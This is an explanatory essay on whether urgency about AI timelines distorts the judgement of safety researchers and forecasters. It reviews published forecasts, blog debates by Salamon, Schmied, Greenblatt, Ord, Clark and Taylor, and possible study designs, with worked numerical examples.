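# Does urgency about AI timelines impair the judgement of researchers and forecasters?

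## What urgency is and how its effect on judgement could be measured

An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. The full estimate is a probability distribution over years, but people usually quote one number from it, most often the median, which is the year by which they think there is a 50% chance of reaching that level. People who work on AI safety and governance use these estimates when they choose research problems, plan careers or decide how hard to press for a slowdown. Many of them now have short timelines, meaning that they put much of their probability on the next few years, and some work as if in an emergency.

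A researcher who believes that little time remains may skip checks, fixate on a particular year or read weak evidence as strong. She may also drop distractions and concentrate on what matters. Almost nobody has directly measured which of these happens, partly because "urgency" and "judgement" can each mean several things.

### How far apart timelines stand

A timeline forecast is usable only if it specifies its milestone. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Reporting only "2034" would leave out how widely his forecast is spread. He estimates use separately from ability, giving only a 50% chance that such an AI would be doing at least half of those jobs within ten years of its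 arrival.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has timelines near the short end of the range. On 10 November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the best humans in the world without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The group's older forecasts are hard to compare with these because, until August 2026, it was unclear whether its forecasts allowed for government intervention. The group then decided that they describe progress as fast as is technically feasible.

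The Forecasting Research Institute got a very different answer when it surveyed its standing panel of experts in April and May 2026. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of such forecasts, gives the panel's median year as 2050 for AI that surpasses a top-10% expert at 90% of non-physical work and costs at most five times as much as a human. The institute's own report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), states that this median assumes AGI arrives before 2100, and that the panel's median chance of that was 80%. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance implied by a median gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

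Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, falls in between. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) gives Metaculus's early-2026 forecast as a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In July 2026, the site's own question list showed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

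Question wording can produce a much larger gap. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 1,580 researchers who had published in leading AI venues in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2042. They gave the same chance of machines being able to automate every occupation by 2098. The two milestones sound nearly equivalent, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year difference. Only a tenth of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading companies were probably under-represented.

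The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions and partly because they were made at different times. The institute's panel and the Metaculus figures predate an autumn 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on how much AI is speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. Many people changed their forecasts in response to that report. Eli Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher, for example, moved from about 2030 to 2027.

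Disagreement remains. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) puts the same milestone at somewhat under 50% for 2027. Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, in November 2026, that the fast forecasts rest on benchmarks that overstate the systems' abilities. He reads data from inside OpenAI and Google as showing that AI manages much shorter tasks in real research than those forecasts project, and that the gap is widening.

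### Belief, feeling and the clock

People often confuse three things when they discuss "urgency". The first is the belief that AI is near, which is a judgement about probability. The second is the feeling that one must act now. The third is working under a deadline, where a date cuts the work short whatever the worker believes or feels.

The November update contains all three, or nearly. The belief is the forecast for 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, expressed the feeling in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, saying he was "scared, sad, and angry". The time pressure shows in the opening note, where Lifland and colleagues said that they wanted to publish quickly because the topic was urgent, that the modelling might contain errors, and that they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They appear to have chosen to hurry because of what they believed, rather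 than to meet a deadline set by someone outside the group.

Mowshowitz, by contrast, broke off his discussion of why progress had sped up because he was short of time, which he attributed to travel and a busy week of AI news. He would have been just as rushed if his median timeline had been 2060.

A person's sense of urgency may also not match their timeline. Someone with a median of 2030 may stay calm because she expects things to go well, or because she thinks nothing she does will matter. Someone with a median of 2045 may feel pressed if he thinks the necessary preparation takes twenty years. A task's urgency depends on how the time available compares with the time needed, and a timeline estimates only the time available.

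An experiment that gives people ten seconds per question measures the effect of time pressure. It is weak evidence about the judgement of a frightened researcher who has ten months to finish a paper, and even weaker evidence about a calm researcher who expects AGI in 2028.

### Why acting on an early date need not be a bias

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive early, and that her work would be six times as useful if it does. The early case gets a weight of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, and the late case 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. She should therefore put more effort into the early case, even though she thinks it will probably not happen. An observer who saw only how she spent her time would conclude that she was sure of short timelines.

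The argument goes back to *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), which starts from the premise that nobody knows how hard the problem of AI safety is, to within several orders of magnitude. Given that uncertainty, the chance of solving it grows roughly with the logarithm of the total work done. One extra unit of work therefore adds a chance proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work that people will have done by the time they need the answer. If AI comes early, x is small and an extra unit counts for more. It also counts for more because people have a better idea of what will be useful in the near future than in the far future.

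He wrote S for the problem if AI comes soon (within twenty years) and L for the problem if it comes later (twenty to seventy years out). The relative value of a little extra work on each is then

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

where p is the probability of facing that problem, n is how relevant today's work will be to it, and r is the total resources it will receive. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates of each ratio. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3, so work on the early case came out about three times as valuable even though they thought it less than a quarter as likely.

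Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that these inputs were uncertain. Taking the lowest estimate anyone gave for each ratio yields about 0.12, and taking the highest yields 153. The model also assumes that work done now doesn't affect how much others do later, so he built a second model with the opposite assumption, in which early effort attracts more effort and the total grows exponentially. The relevant ratio in the second model is the work already done on each problem, with a median of 3 in favour of the soon case. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work aimed at the later case worth about 1.5 times as much as work aimed at the soon case. He expected the truth to lie between the two models, and took them together as weak support for shifting effort towards early scenarios.

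He counted anything up to 2035 as "soon", and the Metaculus median now falls within that period. The probability ratio that held his result down has presumably risen a good deal since. The resource ratio may have fallen, because far more people now work on the early case, and this part of the argument tends to weaken as people act on it. If the researcher's sixfold advantage comes entirely from the scarcity of early-case work, and others double that work, her advantage falls to threefold. The weights become 0.6 for the early case and 0.8 for the late case, so the late case leads. If everyone in a community applies the argument separately, using the old factor, together they will put too much work into the early case, even if no one has misjudged a probability.

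Cotton-Barratt also asked which way people would err by default. A preference for what is near and concrete should draw them toward early scenarios, while fear of looking foolish when the date passes should push them away. In 2015 he thought the fear was probably stronger, but it is doubtful that this still holds in circles where short timelines are common.

None of this justifies changing the probability itself. The researcher's weights of 1.2 and 0.8 put 60% of her effort into early scenarios, but she should still believe they are 20% likely. If she puts their probability at 60% after a year of working on them, with no new evidence, she has made an error. To detect bias, a study has to measure people's probabilities separately from their plans.

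### What good judgement consists of

The simplest component of judgement is accuracy, which can be measured only on questions that can be settled. Lee points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" and doesn't define AGI. Without a definition, nobody can mark the prediction right or wrong at the end of the year.

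For forecasts that resolve, a common measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of five events and three of them happen. Each event that happens adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each that doesn't adds 0.8² = 0.64, for a total of 1.40 and a score of 0.28. If she had said 60% each time, the total would have been 1.20 and the score 0.24. Saying 50% each time, which requires no knowledge of the events, would have scored 0.25, so she was confident enough at 80% to do worse than someone who knew nothing about them.

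Her problem in that example is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Events given an 80% probability should happen about four times in five. But five events are far too few to show that she is poorly calibrated, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 80% five times will see three or fewer of the events happen about 26% of the time. AGI will arrive at most once, so no one can check the calibration of a single timeline. Researchers have to score the same person on many smaller questions and assume that the skill carries over to AGI timelines.

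Good judges also change their estimates by the right amount. Suppose someone gives early arrival a 20% probability, then sees a result that is three times as likely if arrival is early as if it is late. The odds go from 1:4 to 3:4, so the new probability is about 43%. They would be overreacting if they jumped to 80% and neglecting the evidence if they stayed at 20%.

Real cases are harder to grade, as the November revisions show. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive model-based forecast in the AI Futures group, Kokotajlo's, had given under 4% to a speed-up as large as the one the group now derived from METR's report. A surprise that large warrants a large revision if the measurement is good. But METR's estimate that the pace had doubled had a range of 1.3 to 3, and, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic had redacted some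 of the key findings. He argued that people who made large revisions in November had been too slow before, because company statements had pointed to the acceleration for months, but he also worried that some were now going too far. To tell which of these is true of a given person, one would need to know what she had already taken into account as well as the size of her revision.

Breadth of search means how many explanations or options a person considers before settling on one. Lifland and colleagues showed some breadth despite their hurry. They ran several different extrapolations, with median dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and looked for reasons their earlier model had failed. However, at least two of the methods rely on data about one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

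Last, a sound plan still works if the date turns out to be wrong. Mowshowitz rejects any plan that assumes there is more time than 2027 allows, and any plan in which everything happens in 2027 with no fallback if it does not. How well a person forecasts does not determine whether their plan passes this test.

### What causes what

Suppose a survey found that the researchers who feel most urgency also have the worst Brier scores. Three explanations would fit this correlation. Urgency might impair judgement, or the error might come first. For example, someone who misreads a chart of AI progress could get a short timeline from the mistake and then feel alarmed. A third factor might also produce both, such as an anxious temperament or a circle of friends in which dramatic forecasts earn respect. Calming people down would help only if the first explanation were correct.

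A correlation between urgency and better judgement would also be hard to interpret. Staff inside AI companies see unreleased systems, which could make them both more alarmed and better informed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that most forecasters expected slower progress than occurred in the eighteen months before October 2026. If that is right, people with short timelines will have scored well recently whether they were frightened or calm.

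A study could settle the matter by assigning urgency at random. Experimenters would recruit working researchers and forecasters, record their timelines and test their accuracy beforehand, then independently vary their beliefs about timelines, how alarmed they feel and how much time they have. Some participants would get a true but selective set of evidence for short timelines, and others a matching set for long ones. Each set would come in an alarming or a neutral tone, and participants would have two hours or two weeks, making eight groups in all. The experimenters would use questionnaires to check that each treatment changed only what it was meant to change, since an alarming text might easily change beliefs too.

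Afterwards, all participants would forecast the same questions, which would resolve within months. Many of these should have nothing to do with AI, because a selective briefing on AI could change scores on AI questions merely by informing or misinforming people. Participants would also respond to a new piece of evidence whose strength the experimenters had fixed in advance, list the explanations they considered, and draft a plan. Graders who did not know which group each participant was in would assess how well the plan would work if advanced AI arrived in 2028 and if it arrived in 2045. At the end, the experimenters would give everyone the evidence they had withheld.

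Recruiting enough participants would be a serious obstacle. Suppose individual Brier scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.08 and alarm changes them by 0.02, though both figures are guesses. Detecting that effect with the usual 80% power would take about 250 people who read the alarming text and 250 who don't. An effect half as large would require four times as many people, and there are not many thousands who do this work for a living.

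The other obstacle is that an alarming text affects people for an afternoon, while the researchers and forecasters in question have been alarmed for years. An experiment would therefore need a companion study that records the same people's felt urgency and forecasts every month over a long period. Comparing each person's results at different times controls for fixed traits such as temperament, and the order of events helps to show whether the alarm or the errors came first. A shock like the METR report would be useful to such a study if enough participants had joined before it. Because the report was informative as well as alarming, the scores to compare would be those on questions it had no bearing on.

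## Arguments that an emergency mindset harms or helps thinking

Without a study of that kind, people have mostly argued the question from general principles, in blog posts and the comments under them. Some of those who think urgency harms thinking blame the intensity of the effort, and others blame hurrying when nobody knows what to do. Those who think urgency helps usually credit how soon advanced AI is expected. Each explanation has different implications for whose thinking we should expect to suffer.

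### Borrowing from the future

In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Salamon (2022) addressed people who had told her they were putting parts of their normal lives on hold because of AI. She co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. LessWrong, the forum that published the post, later listed it among the best of its year.

She first notes that people can get more done on a narrow task for a while by using up something they will need later. They might skip meals, sleep and exercise, run up debts or call in favours. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long the emergency lasts. Someone with five hours to deal with a problem may do well to stay up all night, but someone with a year should sleep normally.

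Whether working longer hours increases a researcher's total output can depend on how long she keeps it up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she goes from 40 hours a week to 60 and at first gets 1.5 times as much done, but wears down so that her output falls by 2% each week. After six months she has done about 31 normal weeks of work, compared with 26 for a colleague who kept to 40 hours. After two years she has done about 66, compared with his 104.

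Whether an emergency mindset helps depends on how long the emergency lasts and on whether the person knows what to do. Salamon gives the example of someone who will lose her home unless she pays the mortgage. She knows exactly what would help, so it may make sense for her to work long hours at a job that leaves her too tired to think. Someone who doesn't know what would help is better served by wide reading, varied skills and friendships, because these are useful for many possible problems. Salamon thinks this is true even when time is short.

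She said she would not be surprised if the period of highest risk from AI came within a couple of years, or after more than thirty. Her main argument was that nobody had a good understanding of how to make AI safe, so people who were exhausting themselves on one particular approach might contribute at least as much, even over five years, by building general abilities instead. Short timelines alone don't refute this argument, because a researcher who moves her median from 2040 to 2029 doesn't thereby learn how to use the time she has left.

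A commenter named Buck argued the other side, though he said he was very unsure. He thought some people are worth hiring for AI safety work if they can work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work 35. He suggested it might be best for these people to try working 60 hours and leave the field for good if they burn out, especially if many more people will soon arrive to replace them.

Salamon conceded more in her reply than in the post. She agreed that 60 obsessive hours a week would probably produce more if safety depended on a single engineering project and each person mattered to it for only a year or two. She even thought it would feel saner, because people who cap their hours in a real crisis may do it by shutting out how much is at stake. But she thought that no single project was actually most of what mattered, and that the work was confusing enough that people had to notice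 small mismatches between what they were doing and what made sense, then backtrack even if they lost face. She expected people averaging 35 hours to do this more than people averaging 60.

She also gave her own experience as a caution. In 2009 she told herself she needed to work hard for only five years, perhaps ten, and could cut corners because after that she would be a negligible part of the effort. In 2022, however, she still thought she mattered to the effort.

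If Salamon is right, long hours should do little harm to the judgement of people with well-specified tasks and more harm to that of people choosing between research directions, whatever their timelines. An organisation could check this by comparing how quickly each group drops a failing project in busy and quiet periods. Her conclusion may also apply less than it did in 2022 to any part of the field where people now know better what to do.

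Salamon thought that treating AI as an emergency can wear people down, but that it can also be a "wake-up call", like a brush with death that makes someone drop habits and obligations she never chose. She suggested distinguishing the two by their effect on a person's long-term abilities. Someone who has woken up exercises, studies, faces small conflicts and tries research that might surprise her. A person who is giving up long-term abilities to get more done now lives on stimulants, has no time for textbooks and can't take an interest in anything new. Both may say the same things about AI and give the same median date, so a survey that measured only alarm would group them together.

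Ben Pace, reviewing the post for LessWrong's retrospective on 2022, added a reason to distrust the feeling of emergency. He had noticed that he was drawn to situations where "all the moves are forced moves". In a fire, the trade-offs are easy and any harder question gets a strict time limit. Someone who likes this about emergencies has a motive to keep seeing one after the evidence for it has weakened. One sign of this would be a researcher who learns that she has more time than she thought but doesn't change how she works.

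### Slack, and alarms that spread

Slack is time, energy and attention that a person hasn't committed to any task. Salamon's argument draws on an earlier post by the LessWrong writer Raemon, who wrote that slack lets people notice subtle things, including whether they are thinking about the right problem. By this reasoning, a fully committed researcher can still do the next step of a plan well, but nothing prompts them to ask whether the plan is any good.

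In the comments, Raemon quoted the writer Ben Hoffman's argument that the Jewish Sabbath works as an alarm for a lack of slack, because a person who keeps finding it impossible to stop for one day a week is in a permanent state of emergency, whether or not she has noticed. Another commenter, who keeps the Sabbath, said it was often his most productive day, and that a paperback picked up at random the previous Saturday had given him an idea for a neglected cause. That is one anecdote, from someone who already liked the practice. The Sabbath test may be more useful to researchers, because counting the days on which someone did no work doesn't depend on how stressed she thinks she is.

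Salamon cut a further argument from the post because she was less confident in it, and published it as a comment. She argued that messages of the form "this is an emergency, act now and tell others" get people to pass them on, much as chain letters do, and that rushed people check less carefully. A bad argument can therefore spread because its urgency keeps people from examining it. She based the claim that hurry worsens decisions on what others had told her about con artists and about research on biases, so the evidence for it has to come from the laboratory findings.

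She added that none of this makes any particular alarm false. She advised asking whether a claim had come through people who had thought it through or through people who were frightened, and then examining it slowly, after acting if there was no time before. She also pointed out that "X is in a bad way" is always a safer bet than "X is in a bad way, and you should wear yourself out doing Y about it", because the longer claim can be wrong in more ways. If she is right about how alarm spreads, alarming claims about AI should spread further than calm ones that are equally well supported, and the people who repeat them should be worse at explaining the reasons for them. This should apply equally to predicted dates and to plans.

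The commenters' best objections concern how people would use their spare time. Pace doubted that people spend most of their free time building abilities. He thought much of it goes to being happy in the moment and gaining a bit of local status, by texting friends or watching YouTube. Little is lost if an emergency displaces that kind of activity. A commenter called steven0461 asked how an hour spent on Egyptology or repairing motorcycles would do more about AI risk than an hour spent thinking about AI risk. This is hard for Salamon to answer, because her principles imply that general abilities are worth something, but not how many hours should move from AI risk to building them.

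Rob Bensinger liked the post but thought many readers needed nearly the opposite advice. Some people, he said, ask too little of themselves and wrongly believe they would break if they tried something harder. He was also wary of a wider set of posts that describe not worrying with words like "healthy" and "grounded" instead of arguing for it. Salamon answered that she had not meant to write a rallying cry against burnout, and that rallying cries get in the way of finding out what is true.

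### When effort bends the evidence

In *A simple argument for trying less hard*, Schmied (2026) argues that people who work on the long-term future should, other things equal, try less hard. They are very unsure whether they are doing good or harm, so they should take great care over their reasoning. But trying very hard distorts reasoning, because it encourages people to justify what they are already doing and leaves them less slack to reflect on it. Unlike the usual warnings against overwork, which appeal to burnout, this argument also applies to people who can keep up long hours indefinitely.

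It is uncertain whether AI safety work does more good than harm. Schmied noted that it contributed, to varying degrees, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies now building the most powerful systems. He also listed the possibilities that bad regulation could make things worse, activism could turn people against the cause, and weak safety research could create false confidence. He was sceptical of several items on his list but thought none could be ignored. He also quoted Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who put the balance of good over harm at "worse than 51/49".

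When a project is almost as likely to do harm as good, a small loss of judgement can cancel the gain from working harder. Suppose a project does either good or harm of equal size, in proportion to the effort put into it. Its expected value is the effort multiplied by the difference between the chance of good and the chance of harm. With a 51% chance of good and a 49% chance of harm, one unit of effort has an expected value of 0.02. Doubling the effort doubles that value, unless the extra strain makes the person worse at spotting a harmful project. If the chance of good falls to 50.5%, the gain disappears. For someone who starts at 90%, the chance would have to fall to 70% to cancel the gain. This is why Schmied thinks his argument has less force for people who work on global health and care mainly about welfare in the near term.

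The weak point in Schmied's argument is his claim that the harder people push towards a goal, the more they bend the evidence to justify it. In a footnote he called this well known in psychology, but he named no study and added that the AI model Opus 4.8 had written the sentence. The claim may be right, but he doesn't indicate how large the effect is, and the calculation depends on its size.

Schmied then went further, drawing on active inference, a theory in neuroscience in which the brain represents both beliefs and desires as expectations about the world. He suggested that wanting something therefore shifts a person's basic perception towards a world in which she gets it, and that she may not be able to correct for this fully by resolving to be objective. This argument is speculative, as he acknowledged, and it also applies more widely than his purpose requires. If wanting distorts belief,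 a researcher who goes home at five but cares desperately about her project has the same problem as one who stays until midnight, and working less would not cure it.

Several readers accepted the worry but not the remedy. One said that reflecting on one's course is also a way of trying hard, so the advice was really to push less hard in a direction fixed in advance. Schmied was unhappy with his own framing but still thought that a conscious effort to be objective may not be enough. Another commenter questioned whether individuals need to reason well at all, since the prosecution and defence in a court are both committed to their conclusions beforehand and the better argument can still win. Schmied replied that this needs feedback. A business that misjudges its market goes bankrupt, but nothing forces people to stop when they are wrong about their effect on the far future. He also guessed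 that the most influential people tend to work the hardest, which would make the problem worse.

His reply is strong, but it doesn't defeat the comparison with a court. A trial works because someone has the job of arguing the other side. A research group could likewise give a few people with no stake in its plan plenty of time to argue against it. Schmied suggested something similar when he said he would think more of a hard worker who warned others, "I can't really clearly think about what I'm doing because I'm working so hard". Other people could then question her work for her.

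The same commenter objected that doing less is also a choice with consequences. Schmied agreed, and said his point was one consideration among many. He didn't know how hard people in the field were working, and accepted that the arguments for trying even harder might outweigh his.

Schmied distinguished his argument from Salamon's by saying, in what he admitted was something of a caricature, that hers assumes more AI safety work is good and only the right kind is hard to find. His argument requires no view about how hard the problem is. He argues that working hard is dangerous when people don't know whether their work helps, and timelines matter only because a near date is one reason people push themselves. A researcher who works flat out should therefore be affected even with a median forecast of 2060, while a relaxed one should not be, even with a median of 2028. Experimenters could test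 this by giving both researchers evidence of known strength against their own projects and equally strong evidence on an unrelated question. If Schmied is right, the hard worker should update too little on her own project and about the right amount on the other question. The experimenters would need to record how much each researcher believed in the project before starting, because people work hardest on what they already believe in.

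### What a near date does for thinking

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in a 2026 essay that people should spread their timelines widely and plan for late arrival as well as early. Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that most people should still focus on short timelines. Most of his reasons concern leverage, the difference a given effort makes, which the first section discussed. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes that part of the case. Greenblatt also wrote that it is easier to think in "near mode" about short timelines, and he expected this to help mostly by avoiding cognitive biases.

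In near mode, people think about a concrete situation with particular people and obstacles, while in far mode they think in outlines and ideals. Someone planning for AGI in 2028 has to deal with companies, laws and officials that mostly exist already, so a critic can point to the step that will fail. Someone planning for 2045 can assume a wise international agency that doesn't exist yet. In his exchange with Salamon, Bensinger warned that people picture the world after AGI as fantastic and vast, with nothing humdrum in it, and so fail to connect it with ordinary goals such as their children living long lives.

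Greenblatt mentioned the benefit only in passing and offered no evidence for it, but a stronger case can be made. Someone who works on the next two years makes many claims that events will soon confirm or refute, so she gets the feedback whose absence worries Schmied, while someone who works on 2045 could be wrong for a whole career without finding out. On this view, the benefit comes from working on a near date, not from long hours or alarm. One could test this by asking the same researchers to write plans for both 2028 and 2045, then having graders count the specific steps and contradictions in each. If Greenblatt is right, the 2028 plans should have more specific steps and fewer contradictions, even when their writers expect AGI much later.

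That last group shows that people can be in near mode without holding the belief. Greenblatt himself was uncertain about the date. He gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance that it would be within five.

In an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord argued that detailed work on short timelines is less useful if AI arrives late, because the details will have changed. He agreed that such work is more concrete, but he rejected the advice to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two. He said that trying to build a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if AGI is two years away, but could be the most important thing to do if it is ten years away. A person who thinks only about short timelines may never consider such a project.

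Ord gave a historical example of what longer thought can produce. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their nuclear bombers, and each needed proof that the other had done it. Eventually someone proposed sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord contrasted this with people who think for less than a day about how to verify an AI treaty between the United States and China and conclude that it is probably impossible. That is a clear example of bad judgement from too little thought, but it doesn't show whether people give up early because they are frightened or because they are bored.

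The strongest practical argument for urgency is that deadlines force choices and end unproductive debates. A list of considerations like Schmied's has no natural end, and Schmied admitted that his had sometimes overwhelmed him and tempted him to avoid the subject. Having more time doesn't guarantee that people will use it to reflect. Considering fewer options when time is short may also be rational, because each week of thinking uses up a larger share of the time left.

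How much thinking a researcher should give up to save time depends on how much time is left. Suppose she must choose between two projects, one of which will produce a unit of value each week and the other nothing. She is 60% sure which is which, and four weeks of investigation would make her 90% sure. With ten weeks left, she should start at once, for an expected 6 units rather than the 5.4 she would get by investigating first. With two years left, she should investigate first, for an expected 90 units rather than about 62. The two options are equally good with twelve weeks left.

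Judging by these made-up numbers, the defence seems to work better for a parliamentary vote next month than for AGI in 2028. Even someone with very short AI timelines can spend a month in doubt, unless a nearer deadline falls within that month. If deadlines only cut out idle debate, groups with a fixed decision date should settle more questions without later reversing more of their decisions. More reversals would suggest that the deadlines also cut out useful doubt.

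### Bets that pay only if the date is early

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, examined his own urgency in *Import AI 405*, a March 2025 issue of his newsletter. He believed that powerful AI would probably arrive during the current American presidential term, but so far he had advocated only what he called "no regret" actions, which he thought useful whether AI arrived in 2030 or 2040. These included third-party testing, better government monitoring of the economy, investment in chip manufacturing and electricity, and better security at AI companies. He concluded that they would almost certainly not be enough if powerful systems came in late 2026 or 2027.

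He then named three stronger actions and the downsides each would have if he was wrong about the date. Extreme security at the companies would make staff miserable and slow the work, and the companies might later return to lax security. Compulsory testing before release would add friction and could provoke a backlash, and he saw a preview of that in the 2024 fight over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Loud demonstrations of how people could misuse AI might persuade politicians, but they would stop listening if the harms then failed to appear, and in the meantime the demonstrations could inspire someone to misuse AI.

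Clark didn't choose among these. He called the questions extremely hard and asked for a wider and more open discussion of the trade-offs. His essay shows that someone who believes in short timelines can still examine what follows if he is wrong. It can't show that urgency improved his thinking, since nobody knows what he would have written if his median forecast had been 2045. He also had an interest in the answer, because Anthropic would bear much of the cost of tighter security and compulsory testing.

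Clark's sorting of the actions is also disputable. He counted investment in chip manufacturing among the actions nobody would regret, but Salamon's list of resources worth having as AI approaches includes time, and in particular chip manufacturing that is less advanced than it might have been. If she is right, some of the actions Clark considered safe do harm no matter when AI arrives, so Schmied's problem of not knowing whether an action helps or harms applies here too.

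If a policy that bets on early AI gains B when AI comes early and loses C when it comes late, it is worth adopting when the probability of early arrival exceeds C/(B + C). A policy that would gain four times what it might lose needs a probability above 20%. Applying this rule requires an estimate of the loss if AI comes late, which someone who feels urgency would probably leave out. Researchers could check this by collecting policy proposals from people with different timelines and counting how many state what would be lost if AI came late.

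## Motives for believing that AI is near or far

Ben Pace admitted that he likes emergencies, and such a preference could affect when a person expects AI to arrive as well as how they work. People may also want AI to be near or far because of money, their standing among colleagues or their life plans. Observers may therefore blame urgency for a bad forecast when the error came from funding or from fashion in the field.

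### How an honest belief can lean

Motivated reasoning means handling evidence so as to reach a conclusion one has a motive to hold. It doesn't require lying. Suppose a researcher whose grant depends on AGI being early starts out thinking it is as likely to arrive before 2035 as after. Ten independent results bear on the question. Five are each twice as likely if AGI is early, and five are each twice as likely if it is late. If she read all ten, she would stay at 50%. Instead, she reads the five that favour early AGI and three of the others, then stops looking. Her odds are now 2⁵ to 2³, or four to one, which is 80%, even though every result she read is genuine and she gave each its proper weight.

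She could also reach 80% after reading everything. Suppose two of the five results on each side have a flaw that only a careful reader would find. If she checks only the unwelcome results, she discards two and again has five against three. If she had checked both sides, she would have three against three and still be at 50%. She can defend both rejections because the flaws are real. Her mistake was accepting the two flawed results on the other side, which nobody is likely to ask her about.

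Social rewards affect which opinions people share, and therefore which ones others hear. Imagine 100 researchers, 30 of whom expect AGI early and 70 late. If early forecasts bring attention and invitations, perhaps 60% of the people who hold them will speak publicly, compared with 10% of the rest. Even if they all say what they believe, the public will hear from 18 researchers who expect AGI early and 7 who expect it late. A newcomer who counted them would conclude that 72% of researchers expect AGI early.

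In many fields, events soon expose errors like these. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses research on expertise to list the conditions under which experts judge well, such as repetitive tasks and quick feedback. Armstrong and Sotala thought AI timelines clearly met only one condition, that people expect some errors. Most forecasters never find out how wrong they were, so a motive can keep affecting their estimates for decades.

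### Taylor's case against short timelines

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam* that several pressures were making people believe in short timelines.

Companies have a financial interest in telling investors that powerful AI is close, and Taylor thought safety organisations also had a financial incentive to say so. If a rival company or China will soon build dangerous AI, people who promise to build it safely first have what she called "a moral claim to resources". She cited a survey of technology executives as a sign of how far the distortion had spread. According to one commenter, 73% of the executives expected the singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, in less than ten years.

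She also described an unnamed AI organisation that thought AGI would probably come within 20 years. It kept many of its reasons secret because publishing them might help someone build AGI sooner. Its belief that AGI was near thus gave it a reason for secrecy, and outsiders could then neither check the forecast nor tell whether the secrecy was necessary.

Taylor's evidence about the treatment of critics came from a quarrel on Twitter. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising deep learning, had quoted the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as saying that deep learning needed to be extended to reasoning and causality, and added that he had been saying much the same since 2012. Several researchers attacked him, arguing in part that everyone in the field already knew this. Taylor asked why, if everyone knew, so many people still expected AGI soon. She took the replies as a sign that insiders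 disliked public discussion of the field's weaknesses.

The researchers' quarrel with Marcus is weak evidence for Taylor's thesis. A commenter thought they objected because Marcus seemed to be claiming credit for their ideas. One of the people Taylor had quoted replied that the quotation lacked context, and she added a link to the reply. This person was also more sceptical than Marcus that AGI would arrive soon, so a wish to protect short timelines can hardly explain their hostility.

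Taylor's use of the word "scam" caused a separate argument. She didn't mean that people were consciously lying. She said she had no idea how aware Bernie Madoff was that he was deceiving people, but that he had run a pyramid scheme either way. Scott Alexander objected that this blurred the difference between lying and honestly reporting an unconsciously biased belief. He expected that Taylor would be offended if he called her a liar and then explained that he meant only the bias everyone has.

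### Could someone tell the same story about long timelines?

Alexander's main objection was that Taylor could have written an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines. We learn little about a hypothesis from evidence that would turn up whether or not it is true. Suppose a determined essayist could find enough anecdotes for a persuasive essay about bias towards short timelines 95% of the time if that bias dominates, and 90% of the time if the opposite bias does. A reader who began at even odds should end up only about 51% confident that bias towards short timelines dominates.

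Taylor answered that she couldn't have made as good a case for the other side without lying. She pointed out that courts still hear cases even though a lawyer can argue for anything, because some cases turn out stronger than others. She also said she couldn't be expected to prove that no equally strong case existed. That is fair, but a court hears both sides before it decides, and her essay didn't present the other side.

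One commenter argued that most AI researchers in 2019 held long timelines and that people associated short ones with hype. Many researchers feared that the field would lose its credibility and funding when the excitement ended, especially those who remembered the "AI winters", when money dried up after earlier promises failed. The commenter linked to public statements by Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Rodney Brooks that AGI was far away. The desire for funding can therefore push researchers towards either short or long timelines, since a bold promise may bring in money this year but cost the field more later.

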